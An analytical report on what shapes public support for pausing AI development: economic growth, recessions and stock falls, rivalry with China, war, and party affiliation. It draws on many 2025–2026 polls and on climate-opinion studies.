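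Past growth might explain the differences that stage of development can't, since China and India have grown much faster than Brazil and South Africa over the past three decades. People who have watched new technology arrive alongside rising incomes may expect the same from AI. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggests this is partly because they live in a society used to rapid change. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also found that excitement about AI seemed tied to people's economic outlook.

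Qian, in *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*, draws a darker lesson from the same history. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and in one industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Qian thinks people learned they could only adapt to such upheavals, and that what looks like enthusiasm for AI may be fear. Someone who fears AI but thinks it is unstoppable might tell a pollster that a pause is pointless, while an optimist would call it unnecessary. If a pause became a real possibility, the frightened person would have a reason to change her mind that the optimist would not.

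Pollsters could test these explanations by comparing regions within China. If growth made people optimistic, support for a pause should be lowest in the coastal provinces that gained most from growth. If people learned from the layoffs to hide their fear, those in the northeast should sound as optimistic as everyone else in an ordinary poll but show more support for a pause in a list experiment.

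Past economic growth best fits the differences between the seven countries, but another explanation fits almost as well. Lundgren and Tallberg think the preference for safety is weak in China and India because both combine a significant AI industry with an earlier stage of development. Brazil and South Africa have smaller AI industries as well as slower growth, so the survey can't separate the two explanations. A poll in Vietnam could help, because its economy has grown quickly without a leading AI industry. Vietnamese respondents should resemble Chinese and Indian ones if growth matters most, and be closer to Brazilians if the AI industry matters more.

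## Would a recession or a market crash weaken support for a pause?

A recession could push opinion of a pause in either direction. People might oppose a pause if AI investment collapsed and they wanted it back, but more people might support one if AI put large numbers out of work. Nobody can yet test either prediction directly, because the United States has had no recession since the open letter of March 2023. The closest case researchers have studied is the recession that began in late 2007, when Americans' concern about climate change fell sharply. Researchers disagree about whether the economy caused that drop.

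### The argument that a pause is unaffordable

People who say the country can't afford a pause argue that AI companies would order fewer chips and data centers, which would lower growth and share prices. They expect that households whose savings had shrunk would then spend less, and that firms unrelated to AI would lose customers and lay people off.

A lot of wealth depends on AI. NDTV reported that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had gained nearly $33 trillion in market value since ChatGPT's release, most of it at firms whose prospects depend on AI. Such firms make up about 70% of the Nasdaq 100 by weight, according to the Los Angeles Times.

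The first step, from a pause to lower investment, is the least certain. Investment would fall a long way if companies were building data centers mainly for future models, and much less if they were building them to serve today's customers.

### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

News reports attribute anywhere from about half to nearly all of recent US growth to AI. The economist Menzie Chinn takes account of imports in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), and his figures imply a net contribution of about zero. The estimates also count different things over different periods.

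| Estimate | What it counts | Period | AI's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | AI-related investment | Year to September 2026 | About half of roughly 2% |
| Analyses cited by the Los Angeles Times | Data center infrastructure | Winter and spring 2025–26 | Nearly all |
| Chinn | Computers and software, minus imported computers and chips | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero |

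AI's share of growth depends on how well the rest of the economy did, so AI can account for nearly all the growth in a quarter simply because everything else did badly. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). That would be 59% of growth in the second quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). It would be only 30% of growth in the third quarter, which statisticians now put at 4.3%.

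Imports make an even bigger difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract spending on foreign goods. If a company buys $1 billion of servers and $800 million of that goes to factories in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion but GDP rises by only $200 million. Chinn found that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), also judged the net contribution smaller than the investment boom suggests. Neither NDTV nor the Los Angeles Times specifies whether its figure subtracts imports. If the figures don't, they overstate how much American production depends on AI.

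An imported server by itself leaves GDP unchanged, because subtracting imports only removes foreign goods that the spending figures already counted. So the Russian newspaper Kommersant is wrong to conclude that AI investment is holding the American economy back, even though analysts at the Russian firm Eyler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in that quarter. Chinn's calculation also mismeasures AI's contribution, because it leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs Americans, and includes software unrelated to AI.

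### Slower growth or a recession

Even a perfect estimate of AI's contribution to growth would not show what a pause would cost, because the workers and money now going into AI could go elsewhere. Yglesias (2026) makes this objection in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* to people who subtract data center construction from growth and assume nothing would replace it.

Some evidence supports the objection. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that some businesses can't find construction workers and that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey attributes the fall to data centers squeezing out home building. An electrician who lost a contract at a data center could probably find work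 on a block of flats.

But developers would need time to plan the flats, and they would build more of them if interest rates fell. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff is less hopeful that rates would fall much. He told the Los Angeles Times that a stock market fall of 30% or more was "entirely plausible" and could easily lead to a recession and widespread financial distress, because the economy depends so heavily on AI. With the national debt already so large, he sees no guarantee that the government's long-term borrowing costs would drop sharply. The government might then have less room to fight a recession or bail out the financial sector than it had in 2008.

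Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects much less damage. It estimates that a pullback in AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth and probably not cause a recession, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Builders would continue projects they had already started, much of the hardware is imported, and technology firms have hired few people they could lay off. Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, would suffer more. The forecast assumes that demand for AI services stays firm, which is plausible in a pause because customers would keep today's models.

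The two forecasts differ mainly in how they treat share prices. Capital Economics lists a fall in AI shares as a risk to consumer spending, while Rogoff starts from a crash. The S&P 500 companies were worth about $66 trillion in early November 2026, so a 30% fall would wipe out about $20 trillion. If American households bore two-thirds of that loss and cut their yearly spending by two cents for every dollar lost, they would, by a rough calculation, spend about $270 billion less a year. That is a little under 1% of US GDP and nearly three times the effect that Capital Economics expects from a pullback.

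A crash might also come without a pause. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times that the AI bubble will very likely burst before Trump's presidency ends, and Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will fall in 2028. If they are right, a pause would partly bring forward losses that were coming anyway, so the pause itself would cost less than the crash that followed it. Voters might not make that distinction, and many would blame the pause if share prices collapsed a month after it began.

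### Two downturns with opposite effects

If AI investment collapsed, share prices would fall, and builders and chip designers would lose their jobs. People worried about their pay would want the investment to return, and a pause would hinder that. The collapse might also make AI look overpriced instead of dangerous, which would remove one reason to want a pause. A collapse should therefore weaken support, although a pause would cost less by then, because companies would already have cancelled much of the spending it would have stopped.

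Suppose AI works so well that firms need far fewer people, and clerks and programmers lose their jobs while profits and share prices rise. Output might keep growing, in which case economists wouldn't call this a recession, even if it felt like one to the unemployed. Support for a pause should rise, since people would have a visible reason to want AI slowed. But the increase might be smaller than expected, because a pause wouldn't remove the models that had already replaced workers, and some of those workers might prefer benefits or retraining.

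Versions of both reactions appeared in American politics after 2008. In 2010, when concern about climate change was low, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened the rules for banks. A downturn may weaken support for limits on industries that people expect to bring back jobs, and strengthen support for limits on industries they blame for it. One recession is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to doubt that downturns always help opponents of regulation.

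Voters might not be able to tell a crash from a downturn caused by AI replacing workers, because unemployment would rise in both. AI companies' profits would be a good clue, since they would collapse in a crash and probably soar if AI were replacing workers, but few people follow them. A firm that lays off staff because its sales have fallen may also prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient. This confusion would make it easier for politicians to influence what people blame for losing their jobs.

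### Concern about climate change after 2008

Climate policy, like a pause, imposes an economic cost now to reduce a danger later. The share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell from about 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010, according to *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, a summary from NCEL, a network of state environmental legislators. *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* (Aton, 2020) reports a similar pattern in Gallup polls. By 2010 nearly half of Americans thought global warming was exaggerated, 15 points more than in 2007, and the share did not return to its earlier level until 2016.

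Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the economy was the main cause of the decline in public concern about climate change. They compared about three decades of opinion polls with economic conditions, and judged that job insecurity explained the decline better than partisan argument, media coverage or the weather did. They also used European polls, where American party politics is an unlikely explanation. But American politics was also changing between 2008 and 2010. Congress debated a bill to cap carbon emissions, and Republicans went from backing John McCain's climate policies to treating leaked emails between climate scientists as proof of a hoax.

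Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, got around part of this problem by comparing states. A debate in Congress reaches every state, but unemployment rose much more in some states than in others. When a state's unemployment rate went up, its residents searched Google less for "global warming". In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were also less likely to think that global warming was happening. Searches measure attention, and someone busy looking for work may stop reading about the climate without changing her mind. Kahn told Aton that a recession distracts people from long-term issues but doesn't turn them into climate deniers, which fits the search data better than the survey answers.

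Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz reached a different conclusion in 2017. They compared surveys of the same 1,043 Americans from 2008 and 2011. According to Aton, they found no significant drop in concern about climate change from unemployment, falling house prices or the harm people said the recession had done them. Instead, people tended to lose interest in climate policy if their member of Congress had begun to vote against environmental laws, which Mildenberger and Leiserowitz interpret as people taking cues from political elites.

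The three studies give different answers partly because they compare different things. The 2017 study followed the same people over time, which removes a source of error in the state comparison, where a new survey may simply have reached more conservatives than the last one. But its first interviews took place in October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so it would miss any change of mind that came with the start of the crisis.

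The 2017 study compares people who suffered more in the recession with people who suffered less, so it would also fail to detect an effect that was the same for everyone, however large. If the national news made all Americans equally anxious, for example, views would have changed as much in towns that kept their jobs as in towns that lost them. Such anxiety is a sociotropic judgement, and Scruggs and Benegal's national figures could reflect it, though mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

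The link with Congress also doesn't prove that voters followed politicians' lead. Representatives may change how they vote because their constituents have changed their minds, and the 2010 election replaced many Democrats with Republicans, often in districts that had already moved to the right.

Later studies suggest that the economy matters more. Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, also followed the same Americans over time. A rise of one percentage point in local unemployment made people in the labour force three to five points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. The effect appeared mainly in this group, so a study that mixed workers with retired people would find a weaker effect. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that exposure to economic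 risk made climate denial more likely among Democrats as well as Republicans. Cues from Republican leaders would not easily explain the effect among Democrats.

However, Meyer's estimate looks too large when applied to the whole country. US unemployment rose by about five points in the recession, which would imply a fall in belief of 15 to 25 points among workers. Workers are about two-thirds of adults, so the national figure would fall by 10 to 16 points even if nobody else changed their mind. That is roughly the entire actual decline, so politicians would have caused almost none of it. Local unemployment and political cues probably both mattered, and people already worried about their jobs may have been easier for Republican leaders to turn against climate policy.

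In *How does an economic shock affect environmental attitudes, preferences and issue importance?*, Rudolph and Gomm (2024) argue that researchers should study not only people's concern but also the policies they prefer and the political importance they attach to them. The two sides of the climate debate are closer on this point than they seem. Leiserowitz told Aton in 2020 that attitudes to climate change would probably hold steady while voters turned their attention to the economy, which is close to Kahn's view. If a recession affected opinion on AI in the same way, polls could show steady support for a pause while fewer people based their vote on it.

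The climate studies are an imperfect guide to a downturn in which AI investment collapses, because few people thought climate policy had caused the 2008 crisis, whereas many would connect an AI crash with attempts to limit AI. The studies are little help for a downturn in which AI takes people's jobs, because global warming had not put Americans out of work.

### The share-price fall of 5 November 2026

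On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite fell 5.5%, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026). It was the worst day for US shares since April 2025. International Business Times UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* puts the loss across the S&P 500 at about $3 trillion. Chipmakers fell furthest, with Nvidia down 9.3% and Advanced Micro Devices down 17.3%, according to NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'*. Democrats had won control of Congress two days earlier, and investors feared this would slow data center construction, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*.

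That explanation is probably right but incomplete. The S&P 500 had its best day in three months on 4 November, after the election results had come in, so investors didn't at first treat them as bad news. But Nvidia fell 3.2% that day, which suggests that the results worried AI investors. Other investors sold on 5 November to take profits from the rally, and Qualcomm, another chipmaker, had published a disappointing forecast.

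Opponents of a pause could argue that if the mere prospect of limits on data centers cost $3 trillion, a real pause would be ruinous. Whether that follows depends on how far the election changed investors' expectations. If fear of restrictions caused the whole fall, then:

fall in share prices = rise in the probability of restrictions × fall in share prices if restrictions were certain

If investors had raised that probability by 20 percentage points, the 4.4% drop would imply a fall of about 22% if restrictions were certain to happen. If they had raised it by 50 points, the implied fall would be about 9%. Nobody observed the change in probability, so the day's losses are compatible with restrictions causing either an ordinary market correction or something approaching Rogoff's crash. Restrictions on data centers would probably also hurt chipmakers more than a pause that let companies keep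 building data centers for existing models.

Most families lost little directly. A family with the median shareholding of about $52,000 would have lost roughly $2,300 if its shares followed the S&P 500. The index was still up 7.4% for the year. Household B from the earlier example, with $500,000 in shares, would have lost about $22,000 in a day, more than the $12,000 it would gain from a pause that removed its entire risk of job loss.

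Two days later, however, Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, argued that slower building caused by shortages of power and chips would force companies to spend more carefully and make the AI boom "longer-lasting and much healthier". Wood has a financial stake in that forecast, but a shareholder who believed it would have less reason to fear a slowdown.

To find out whether the fall changed people's views of AI, a pollster would need answers to an identically worded question from before and after 5 November. If the polls were from October and mid-November, the election would also fall between them, so people might have changed their answers for political reasons. Comparing shareholders with other people would help, because both groups lived through the election but only shareholders lost money directly.

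That comparison needs a large sample. With two polls of 500 shareholders and 500 others each, the change among shareholders would have to differ from the change among the others by about nine points to rule out chance. Interviewing the same people twice would usually allow a smaller sample. Pollsters would also need to ask what people blamed for the fall. A shareholder who blamed the Democrats might turn against limits on AI, while one who blamed a bubble might decide that too much of her savings depended on AI.

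## Do war and rivalry with China weaken support for a pause?

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, most choose safety, usually in both parties. But pollsters describe the safe option as careful development or stricter rules, and none of the polls measures support for a US pause while China continues. Much less is known about how an actual war would affect support for a pause.

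### The argument that a pause would hand China the lead

Supporters of the race argument claim that advanced AI will give the country that builds it first a lasting military and economic advantage, and that China won't stop trying to build it just because America does. They conclude that a pause would leave the dangers of AI in place and put a hostile government in charge of them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is China winning global dominance.

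The argument against a pause is strongest if AI that matches human abilities is close, will arrive suddenly, and will give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. Transformer describes all three beliefs as popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release. If they are true, even a six-month pause could be reckless. Six months matters much less if AI improves gradually and rivals soon copy each other.

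Companies have also used the argument against far milder measures. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave the need to beat it as a reason to loosen copyright rules. The argument could be true even though it serves these companies' interests.

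A better objection is that China may not be racing to build human-level AI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, its main AI plan focuses on spreading the technology through the economy and mentions neither. However, the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI, and the government could change its priorities.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that countries are competing but argues that abandoning regulation still makes them less safe, for three reasons. First, leads in AI don't last. For example, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Second, good regulation slows companies less than they claim, and can help them by making the rules clear. Third, racing without safeguards endangers every country, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then through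 easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through AI that nobody can control.

Abiri is defending regulation, and only part of the reply supports a pause. The second reason doesn't apply, because a pause is meant to stop companies from building more capable systems. The first could support either side. If a lead disappears within about a year, racing for one gains little, but a country that paused alone for a year could also lose its lead.

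The third reason matters most. If uncontrollable AI would be a disaster whoever built it, America gains nothing by building it first. But a pause by America alone wouldn't stop China from building it, so Abiri's reply supports a joint pause much more strongly than a unilateral one.

### How Americans choose between safety and leading China

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they would rather see AI developed carefully to manage the risks or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development. Democrats were more likely to choose it than Republicans, but most voters in both parties did.

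*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 wanted stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. The parties differed clearly, but even on those terms more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, most voters in each party preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Yet most voters in that survey also wanted to protect America's lead and slow China's AI development.

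Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 U.S. adults in June how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI, without mentioning any tradeoff. Leading was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and of little or no importance to 22%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and the gap between people aged 65 and over and those under 30 was wider (56% to 26%).

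Competition with China also ranks below other aims. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so.

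Quinnipiac University's poll that month is the most relevant to a pause, because it covered the pace of AI as well as China. In it, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the poll, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% a faster one. In the same poll, 81% put safety before staying ahead in innovation, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

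At most 23% of respondents wanted neither a stop nor a slowdown, so at least 46% wanted one of these and also thought that competition with China was important. That is two-thirds of everyone who thought it important, so for most of them, wanting to compete with China isn't a reason to keep developing AI at full speed. But more of the public wanted a slowdown than a pause, and some may have chosen a slowdown because they hoped America could still compete.

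### How the wording changes the answer

Support for a pause can depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which amounts to a pause. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. But only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66% preferred.

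The same voters favoured a pause by nearly four to one in one question and rejected it by about three to one in another, and neither choice mentioned China. These figures suggest that opponents of a pause might win over more voters by offering safety standards than by warning about China. The institute presents standards as the sensible middle course and may have welcomed this result, but a 42-point change is too large to dismiss for that reason.

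Pollsters can also make the safe option attractive to people who fear China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a June 2024 poll by the same institute in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters could choose it because they saw China as a threat.

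Another question in that poll gave a less lopsided result. Half of voters wanted America to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted America to outpace China. Even the more cautious option depended on America being ahead and able to make other countries comply.

Many Americans don't think the United States is ahead of China in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Questions about "staying ahead" are therefore based on a premise that many respondents don't believe. Change Research's question described losing the lead only as a possibility, so a voter who chose stricter rules may have been willing to fall behind China, or may have doubted that it would happen.

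Some sponsors of these polls want more regulation. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll that a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned. But Fox News and Quinnipiac also found large majorities for safety, so the sponsors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. To find out what this support for safety means for a pause, a pollster could tell a random half of respondents that China would also stop and the other half that it would continue, then ask both groups whether America should pause.

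### Experiments on arms races and autonomous weapons

The closest existing experiment was part of a survey published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Researchers told every respondent that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, then randomly gave some of them one of three short news articles. One argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

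Everyone then judged whether America should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The article about staying ahead did not clearly change support for either policy. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

This result may be less encouraging for supporters of a pause than it looks, because the experiment couldn't measure the full effect of talk about a race. Even people who read no article had just learned that China was investing billions in AI for weapons and surveillance, so the nationalist article may have added little. It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's didn't. Both concerned the same danger, but the speaker and the message differed, and either could explain the difference in effect.

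Respondents on average weakly supported both policies, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). Voters in the 2025 Change Research survey similarly wanted both strict rules and an American lead. Many voters don't see a conflict between the two until someone points it out, as politicians do when they present them as a choice.

A study of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, suggests that rivalry has more influence. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed such weapons, as did most of the military personnel in the survey. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested whether that opposition depended on the circumstances by randomly varying what people read about the weapons, such as whether they were more effective than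 other weapons or would protect American troops.

People given no extra information tended to oppose autonomous weapons, as in Carpenter's survey, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a talk that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

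Carpenter criticised the study in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) to the complaint that the scenarios all favoured the weapons. Horowitz conceded that none had made them definitely worse than the alternatives, and said that such a scenario would probably have increased opposition. The study also used a convenience sample that didn't represent the whole country. The experiment therefore shows that arguments about necessity can raise support, but not whether they would win against a good counterargument.

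This result doesn't apply directly to a pause. A weapon's main purpose is to counter an enemy, so news that the enemy has one is an obvious reason to want one too. People want or fear AI for many other reasons, such as jobs and medicine, which a rival's progress doesn't change. The result applies better when politicians describe advanced AI mainly as a weapon.

### Why people who fear AI may support its military use

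Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found that people who think AI is dangerous tended to support its use in the armed forces. Their January 2026 survey covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country.

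People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI overall. Among people with similar views on AI's benefits, the use of force and other matters, each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, or a difference of about 0.6 points between opposite ends of the scale. Perceived benefits mattered far more, with an equivalent difference of 2.7 points.

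Jungherr and colleagues suggest that a security dilemma may explain the link. In a security dilemma, one country arms itself for protection, its rivals feel threatened and arm themselves too, and everyone ends up less safe. Someone who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous may want her country's army to have it because she expects other armies to get it. If she reasons the same way about AI in general, fear of AI could lead her to oppose a pause, at least one that her country's rivals didn't join.

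Other survey results fit this explanation less well. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were also more supportive of military AI, although they should have felt less need for it. Some respondents may give high ratings to most statements, which would make both unexpected links look stronger than they are. Jungherr and colleagues offer another possibility, that people who see large risks just regard AI as important.

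Only in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland were people who distrusted Russia more also more supportive of military AI. Trust in China was not clearly related to support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. This gives little support to the idea that fear of China makes people want powerful AI, but the finding is about military uses, not a pause. A person could want the army to use today's models and still want companies to stop building better ones.

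### Wartime rallies and the war with Iran

War poses a more immediate danger than rivalry and gives a government reasons to demand unity. Presidents often become more popular when their country is attacked or goes to war, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later.

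One explanation for why people rally around a president in wartime is that danger makes them identify more strongly with their country and its leader. Another is that opposition politicians stop criticising the president, so voters hear mostly praise. In either case, greater trust in the president could weaken support for a pause if the president opposed one, or strengthen it if the president favoured one.

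The war with Iran had not visibly increased support for Trump by September 2026. Strength In Numbers' *Trump's approval hits a new low of 33% as Republicans sour* (2026) reports that his approval was the lowest in 16 polls since May 2025, even though the war was escalating. His net approval among Republicans and Republican leaners fell from 54 points to 43 in a month. The war was also unpopular with voters in October, according to AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*. It is therefore unlikely to have given Trump much more influence over opinion on AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI.

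No pollster seems to have asked the same question about a pause before and after the war began. The closest substitute is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the share was 53%, so opinion barely changed while the war escalated. But warnings from AI companies that summer could have made people more afraid of AI while the war made them less afraid.

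Other repeated polls are harder to compare. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll put the public interest before innovation. The December poll had asked about China instead of innovation, so any change between the two could be due to the new wording.

The best evidence on war may come from voters who support using force against Iran. Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) reports that 69% of voters supported renewed force in the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, and that two-thirds put the safe use of AI before competition with China. At least 36% must therefore have held both views, which is just over half of those who supported force. Supporting force against one country evidently doesn't commit people to an AI race with another.

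Iran is also a poor test of what a war with China would do, because nobody expects Iran to overtake America in AI during a pause. There seem to be no polls about a pause from Ukraine or Israel, where people have much more experience of war. Even without a rally, the fighting in Iran could affect opinion in both directions. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped American forces choose an unprecedented number of targets there, and that civilian casualties added to concern about its use.

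If a war broke out while a poll was under way, researchers could compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. With 1,000 people in each group, they could detect a change of about 4.4 points or more in support for a pause. The timing would take luck, but a pollster who asked about a pause every week would eventually have a good chance of having a poll under way when a war began.

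### Whether a binding agreement would remove the objection

Even an agreement that bound both countries would leave the fear that China might cheat. Suppose someone thinks a joint pause is the best outcome. She should prefer an agreement to a race if:

probability of cheating × harm if China secretly continues < harm from a race

If she thinks secret Chinese development would be twice as harmful as a race, she should accept the agreement as long as she puts the chance of cheating below 50%. If she thinks it would be ten times as harmful, she should accept only if she puts that chance below 10%. Inspections could reassure her by making cheating less likely and by exposing it before China gained much. Someone who prefers a race even to a pause that both sides keep would reject the agreement however good the inspections were.

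The polls only hint at how many people are in each position. In GovAI's 2019 survey, Americans put the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI follow human values at 48% on average. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, but China isn't an ally. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. International scientific organisations were among their top choices to decide how development should proceed.

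Americans don't seem to object to every deal with Beijing. In the Stagwell release, 73% of voters viewed the extension of a US–China trade deal favourably. But a trade deal has visible benefits, and a breach of one is easier to notice than a secret AI training run. None of these polls included a question about a verified pause by both countries. The two governments haven't made such a pause look likely, since Trump rejected even a slowdown in September 2026 and Beijing objected to one tied to chip restrictions.

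An agreement might also fail to satisfy people who want America to lead, because a pause that both countries kept would roughly preserve their current positions. That would suit people who think America is ahead, but three times as many Americans think China is. Those who think China is ahead and want America to lead could see even a perfectly verified pause as keeping America behind.

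## How does political affiliation shape support for a pause?

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support a pause, but Republicans are divided. In Politico's poll of 13–15 September 2026, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted developers to pause and 28% wanted them to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Among Trump's voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted developers to continue. When Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in April 2023, support did not visibly differ by party.

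Among all 2,064 adults in the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Only 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters didn't know, so people who voted for neither must have been much less certain. If they made up about 40% of the sample, roughly a third of them didn't know. A campaign might find them easier to win over than committed partisans, but many of them don't vote.

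### The party gap since April 2025

Most polls that break down answers by party ask about regulation or the pace of AI rather than a pause. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology.

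That result is weaker evidence against a political divide than it sounds. Party and ideology overlap heavily, so comparing people of the same ideology removes much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans. The result suggests that the party label added little beyond ideology, but liberals and conservatives could still have disagreed. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant left-right difference within seven countries, which is better evidence that ideology matters little.

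Politicians did not send clear partisan signals about AI in 2025 either. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Between the two surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by three points among Democrats and five among Republicans, but both changes could be due to chance.

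At the end of May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI, and AP-NORC did the same in late September. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September and asked whether they put safety or innovation first.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
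| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Politico | 13–15 Sept 2026 | Developers should pause | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 points |
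| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 Sept 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
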